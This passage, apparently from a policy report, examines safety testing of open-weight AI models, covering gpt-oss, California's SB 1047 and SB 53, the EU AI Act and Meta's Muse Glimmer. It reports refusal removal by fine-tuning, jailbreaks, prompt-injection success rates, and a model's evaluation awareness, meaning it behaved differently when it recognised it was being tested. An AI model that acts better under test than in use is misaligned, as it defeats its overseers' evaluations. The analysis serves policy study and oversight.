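An attacker could also try to give gpt-oss more knowledge by restoring the hazardous biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. To test the effect of the filtering, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had seen about twice as much biology-related material. The two models performed about equally well on biology. This suggests that the filtering may not have made gpt-oss safer, but the researchers point out that it may also mean that restoring the data wouldn't help an attacker quickly.

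METR noted another case that OpenAI had excluded from its threat model. A biotechnology start-up with more money than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own legitimate research and then publish the weights. A criminal could then use the improved model without needing the money to train it.

The marginal-risk finding has a different weakness in that it depends on the date of the comparison. When OpenAI began, its main open comparison model was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio's evaluation measured gpt-oss against that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the process. OpenAI then ran its own comparisons and reported that these newer models were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. This made the release look less significant than it had against R1-0528 alone, although gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

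OpenAI compared the worst version of gpt-oss with ordinary versions of rival open models, which didn't get the same malicious fine-tuning or tools. Giving them both would probably have shrunk the gap further. That supports the claim about marginal risk, but it also means the other open models were probably more dangerous than their scores suggested.

Small gains over existing models can also add up. SecureBio's benchmarks put fine-tuned gpt-oss three to five points above R1-0528 on average. Suppose five developers in a row each release a model four points better than the last. Each can truthfully say that its model added little, but the best public model's score has risen by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning, that developers must consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold is supposed to catch this kind of accumulation, but outsiders can't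 tell how close public models are to it because OpenAI doesn't publish the details.

### Whether others have done the same

When OpenAI released the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers in October 2025, it determined that its earlier worst-case results for gpt-oss also applied to them, because it had trained them without adding biology or cybersecurity data. This seems right, since an attacker who can already download gpt-oss gains little by starting from a classifier built on it. A worst-case estimate can apply to models built from the one tested, whereas refusal rates have to be measured again for each new model.

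Google had run the earliest comparable test, on the first Gemma models, but it didn't give NTIA any scores or name any outside reviewers. Meta's pre-release study of Llama 3 tested the model with its refusals intact. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported a test with refusals removed. Other companies may have run such tests privately, but regulators can't use results that haven't been reported.

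Governments and nonprofits have been filling some of the gap after release. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation made a finding about DeepSeek's models as shipped, which is useful to a company choosing a model to build on. A government laboratory could also run worst-case tests on published models and use the same method to compare models from several countries, which developers have little reason to do.

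A later case is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The nonprofit SaferAI found it only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on TechCrunch reporting from the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions.

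The same article mentions that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. But OpenAI's researchers had to simulate removing their model's refusals, a step that was hardly necessary for GLM-5.2. SaferAI's scores describe roughly what an attacker would get from GLM-5.2 on the first day, before any training to make it more dangerous.

The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly didn't cover open models then, so no American agency had to review a model like GLM-5.2 before its release. A developer that repeated OpenAI's study after that release would have to include GLM-5.2 among the open models for comparison, and would find it much easier to conclude that its own model added little to what open models could already do.

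## Developers' arguments in later policy disputes, 2024 to 2026

In the spring of 2024, while NTIA was weighing the comments on open weights, California's legislature was working on a bill that would have legally required some of the testing that developers did voluntarily. Meta and Google had described their safety programs to NTIA as part of responsible open release. The bill's supporters cited the same kind of work as proof that developers could comply without much trouble.

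### SB 1047 and modified copies

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analyzed State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, together with the committee's own amendments. The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, at a computing cost of over $100 million. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as much computing power.

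Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and name the tests it considered sufficient. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from a state-accredited outside auditor.

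Under the bill, the original developer would also have been responsible for copies that other people modified, including by removing safeguards, unless those people used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune them. Llama Guard would therefore have been little help to the developer of an open-weight model, since anyone can leave it out. The developer would have needed to know what the model could do without its protections, which OpenAI's researchers tried to find out about gpt-oss a year later. An earlier version of the bill was more explicit, and counted a dangerous capability even if it emerged only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

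The committee doubted developers could meet this duty. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), but OpenAI said fine-tuning began to change its models' behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The bill made the original developer responsible for modifications that used almost a third as much computing as the training threshold. The committee's remedy was to let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the limits from 2027.

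Critics of the bill worried more about its shutdown requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models, which is impossible for copies on other people's computers. The committee limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control.

The committee also narrowed a clause that worked like a marginal risk test. The earlier draft covered only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without an advanced model. The new draft excluded only harms from information that was already publicly accessible. The committee conceded that this didn't address information that another advanced AI had put on the internet. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, because harms from information made public by one developer's careless release could be excluded when the next developer releases a model.

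### "What they've already committed to doing"

The committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". In an open letter published by Safe Secure AI (2024), supporters argued that companies' existing testing would substantially meet the requirements. Wiener made the same argument, saying that the bill asked large laboratories "to do what they've already committed to doing" (TechYes, *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*).

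A company that advertises its safety testing is in an awkward position when it opposes a law requiring such testing, because if the law would be a heavy burden, the company's testing may be less thorough than it suggests. But being liable for what tests miss is a larger burden than running them. California's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A company might sincerely test for weapons risks and still not want a court to decide afterward whether its tests gave "reasonable assurance".

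In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, Meta vice president Rob Sherman objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill contemplated. Meta had taken the same position with NTIA in March, when it called mandatory benchmarks premature.

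The bill didn't prescribe any benchmark, so Meta could have named its own tests in its protocol, including CyberSecEval and its red-teaming for weapons. Sherman's complaint makes more sense as a worry about liability, since a developer that picks its own tests can't be sure the state will later accept them. But the complaint also makes it harder for Meta to cite those tests as evidence of safety.

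OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter of August 21, using arguments that didn't depend on the state of testing. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, preferred a "clear federal framework" and warned that California could lose talent (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticized a single provision of the bill. That was a good debating point, but a company can reasonably accept every provision of a bill and still think that the wrong government is passing it.

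### Who would bear the cost

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that they supported the goal of responsible development but thought the bill would harm the open-source community. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla compared AI with the early internet and warned that the bill would give a few large companies more control of the field and make AI "less safe — not more".

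The bill covered fine-tuned models as well as new ones, and Mozilla argued that it could therefore cover many small open-source developers without the resources of Google or Microsoft, according to LexisNexis' *Controversial California AI safety bill*. Wiener had already told Meta that the bill "doesn't cover startups", and the June figures support him. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then the 3 × 10^25 operations needed to bring a fine-tuned model under the bill would cost about $30 million, and few small developers spend that much adapting someone else's model.

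The objection was stronger for later years. From 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have set a new limit for fine-tuned models, and the June draft applied the $100 million minimum only to models trained from scratch. Officials would have had to justify a lower limit by showing that the models it covered posed the greatest risk, but a small developer planning two years ahead couldn't have known where the limit would be.

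The bill could also have hurt small developers it did not cover, because they build on weights that larger companies give away. If liability for modified copies had made Meta stop publishing its best models, a start-up using Llama would have had to pay for a closed model or use a Chinese one. The bill's supporters could fairly answer that the duty fell on companies able to spend $100 million and that small developers would have received better-tested models for free, but this answer works only if the large companies keep publishing.

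Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that SB 1047 wouldn't have applied to the Llama models that Meta released in July 2024, so the risk to open-weight models was not immediate. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that companies might still withhold models from California, citing Meta's decision not to release advanced multimodal systems in Europe as a precedent.

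Lofgren also cited NTIA's advice from a week earlier against restricting open weights. But NTIA had also recommended compelling audits where appropriate, and SB 1047's duties resembled those audits more than a ban. The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, argued from Llama 3's popularity. Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* reported over a million downloads of the model and more than 600 derivative models on Hugging Face. These figures show demand for the model, but they also show how many altered versions were in circulation within months, which is why the bill dealt with derivatives.

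Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous.

### Voluntary agreements as a substitute

Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025, which relied mainly on disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement for annual outside audits, but the auditors would have checked only whether each developer followed its own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators removed it before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

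The enacted law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, whether or not they publish the weights. A developer's own program can therefore supply nearly everything the law requires. A summary of a worst-case test on an open-weight model would serve well, but a summary of a much weaker test might also be enough if the company's framework doesn't require a stronger one.

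OpenAI wanted voluntary agreements to replace state duties. Its August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom proposed that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or was working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI systems. On its page about the letter, OpenAI argued that consistent national rules would spur innovation and keep America ahead of China.

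OpenAI had made a similar argument in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI wanted the federal government to offer companies relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. The plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and let developers decide whether to release weights.

The proposal that states accept federal cooperation as compliance makes some sense, since a company shouldn't have to run the same test three times for three governments. But it would work badly for open-weight models if the federal tests didn't cover them. In August 2026, the Trump administration told developers that it wouldn't put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*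 (2026). A state that had accepted the proposal could have excused a company from testing its open models because the company was cooperating on its closed ones.

### Meta and the European code

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Developers of those models must run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public.

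The code of practice is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers should use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff. A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches and finds no one qualified. OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

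Meta lawfully refused to sign the EU's voluntary code, but it is still bound by the AI Act and must find another way to show that its models comply. In 2024 Meta had asked NTIA to build on existing voluntary frameworks instead of hard law. The EU's code was a voluntary framework, though attached to a law. Meta's refusal isn't necessarily hypocritical, because Meta could think the code badly written and had other reasons for concern about its copyright provisions. But the refusal does weaken the suggestion that Meta had been waiting for common standards.

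Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order would stop only new downloads from the developer's site.

### Muse Glimmer

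Meta had become less enthusiastic about open weights by then. In 2024 Zuckerberg had called open-source AI necessary for a positive future, but Fortune (2025) reported that he was more cautious in July 2025, when he wrote about the risks of superintelligence. According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, the poor reception of Llama 4 forced Meta to change its strategy. Meta kept the weights of its next leading model, Muse Spark, private.

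On August 10, 2026, Meta resumed open releases with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters that can use software tools, write code and work through long tasks. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. It is released under Apache 2.0, a license with few conditions. The compressed version fits on a single good graphics card and runs without an internet connection.

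Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, describes tests in four areas: harmful content, actions by automated agents, privacy, and the dangerous capabilities that Meta groups under "preparedness". Attackers who hid instructions in material the model was reading succeeded 28.4% of the time, more often than with Google's Gemma 4 (25.6%) but less often than with Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (40.3%). For ordinary uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer together with filters on its inputs and outputs, and strongly recommends that businesses add their own guardrails.

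Meta's policy on dangerous capabilities didn't require it to assess Glimmer, which isn't "Frontier AI" under that policy because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate risk or lower in chemistry and biology, hacking, and loss of human control. Under the policy, a weaker model counts as a smaller concern even if Meta publishes it and keeps the stronger one on its own servers. Google, by contrast, had held Gemma to a higher standard than its hosted models.

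For chemistry and biology, Meta published scores on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology (WMDP) | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry (WMDP) | 75.2% | 80.5% | 74.8% | 84.2% |
| Fixing laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2% | 75.8% | 69.1% | 81.9% |

These are three of the six, and on all six Glimmer scored below Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to make new threats possible. This is a reasonable marginal risk argument, and a regulator can check it against public figures. But Glimmer came within two points of Kimi K3 on laboratory procedures and can run on a home computer, so it gives nearly the same skill to people who could not afford the larger machines Kimi K3 needs.

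Meta didn't test Glimmer's hacking ability for its preparedness rating. It inferred the rating from Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model that had received the same rating. The inference is probably sound if Muse Spark's rating describes what that model can do without safeguards. It is less sound if the rating depended on refusals or on filters that Meta ran itself. Glimmer's model card also gives no CyberSecEval score, though the model is meant for coding.

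The card doesn't mention an outside tester, a public contest or a worst-case fine-tuning test of Glimmer. Apollo Research, an outside group, had tested Glimmer's parent model, Muse Spark. Meta disclosed in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that Apollo found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen in any model, meaning that Muse Spark often recognized when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, tests will make it look safer than it is. Meta deserves credit for publishing this, but the finding makes conclusions based on Muse Spark's behavior a little less secure.

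### What Zuckerberg argued

Meta published Zuckerberg's long essay *The Future is for Everyone* on the day of the release. He didn't cite any of these tests or mention Llama Guard, CyberSecEval, red-teaming or a contest. He asked the government to reduce the restrictions on training data that American developers face, protect distillation, and leave foreign open models available. He wrote that the American lead over rivals might be only months, so delaying releases by even a month could be damaging.

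His main argument for openness was that power should be widely distributed. One person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, he argued, but if everyone had that skill, defenders would find and fix the weaknesses first. His best example was Hugging Face, which used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself after an OpenAI model hacked it that July, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. This is better evidence for the benefits of open weights than a count of downloads, but it is one case and doesn't show how often attackers gain from the same models. He also compared open models with open-source software, which is a weaker argument because people who misuse a model won't install its updates.

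Zuckerberg addressed biological weapons, which Meta's 2024 case had not done, though it had discussed defenses against phishing. He proposed faster approval of new treatments and controls on the production and distribution of harmful materials, which he expected to be easier to regulate than knowledge. He said that if harmful examples began to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". For open-weight models, that adjustment could affect only later releases.

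His most useful proposal for regulators was that leading laboratories share unfinished versions of new models with the government during training. If this included open-weight models, officials could test them before release, with the company's engineers available to help. But he did not want the sharing to delay public access, so officials could learn that a model was dangerous without gaining any power to stop its release.

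Zuckerberg announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them, and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported the same plan. This would at least require someone other than the chief executive to approve the criteria before a release. He didn't publish the criteria or explain what happens if the directors find that a model fails. He also acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which limits how far its directors can resist him.

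Fortune (2026) reported that critics derided Zuckerberg's essay as fantastical. The Future of Life Institute pointed to hacking incidents involving Meta's own model. The charge of safety-washing doesn't fit the essay well, because Zuckerberg didn't present a toolkit or a test as proof. He asked for looser rules based on a theory about how power should be divided, and left the evidence about the model in a technical document that few legislators will read.

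Meta also said in August that it would soon publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. For that release, it couldn't rely on the argument that the model is weaker than Muse Spark.

### What could count as compliance

Europe's duties for models with systemic risk are the clearest case where a developer could reuse its own safety programs. SB 1047 would have worked similarly.

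| Program | How a developer could use it | What would still be missing for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | As a protection in products that the developer hosts | Protection in copies that run without it |
| Benchmark | As one of its evaluations before release | Scores for a copy without trained refusals |
| Public contest | As adversarial testing | Results before release |
| Worst-case fine-tuning test | As its main estimate of what an attacker could obtain | An outside judgment of the result |

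None of these programs replaces an outside auditor where a law requires one. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can establish whether a company follows its procedures, but the developer could publish new weights soon after it ends. For open models, an audit's timing matters more than its frequency, so SB 1047's requirement of a certificate before release suited them better.

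Two California bills addressed the auditors. Early versions of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety work, and certified developers would have had some protection in court. A certificate for an open-weight model can describe only the version that the developer published, so someone injured by an altered copy might reasonably dispute that protection. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and given people a way to report misconduct. That could make it harder for a company to seek out a lenient auditor, whether or not it publishes its weights.

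Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, so Meta's plan for its directors may already cover part of it. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. An auditor could examine how a company decides to publish weights, but only if the company's instructions include that decision.
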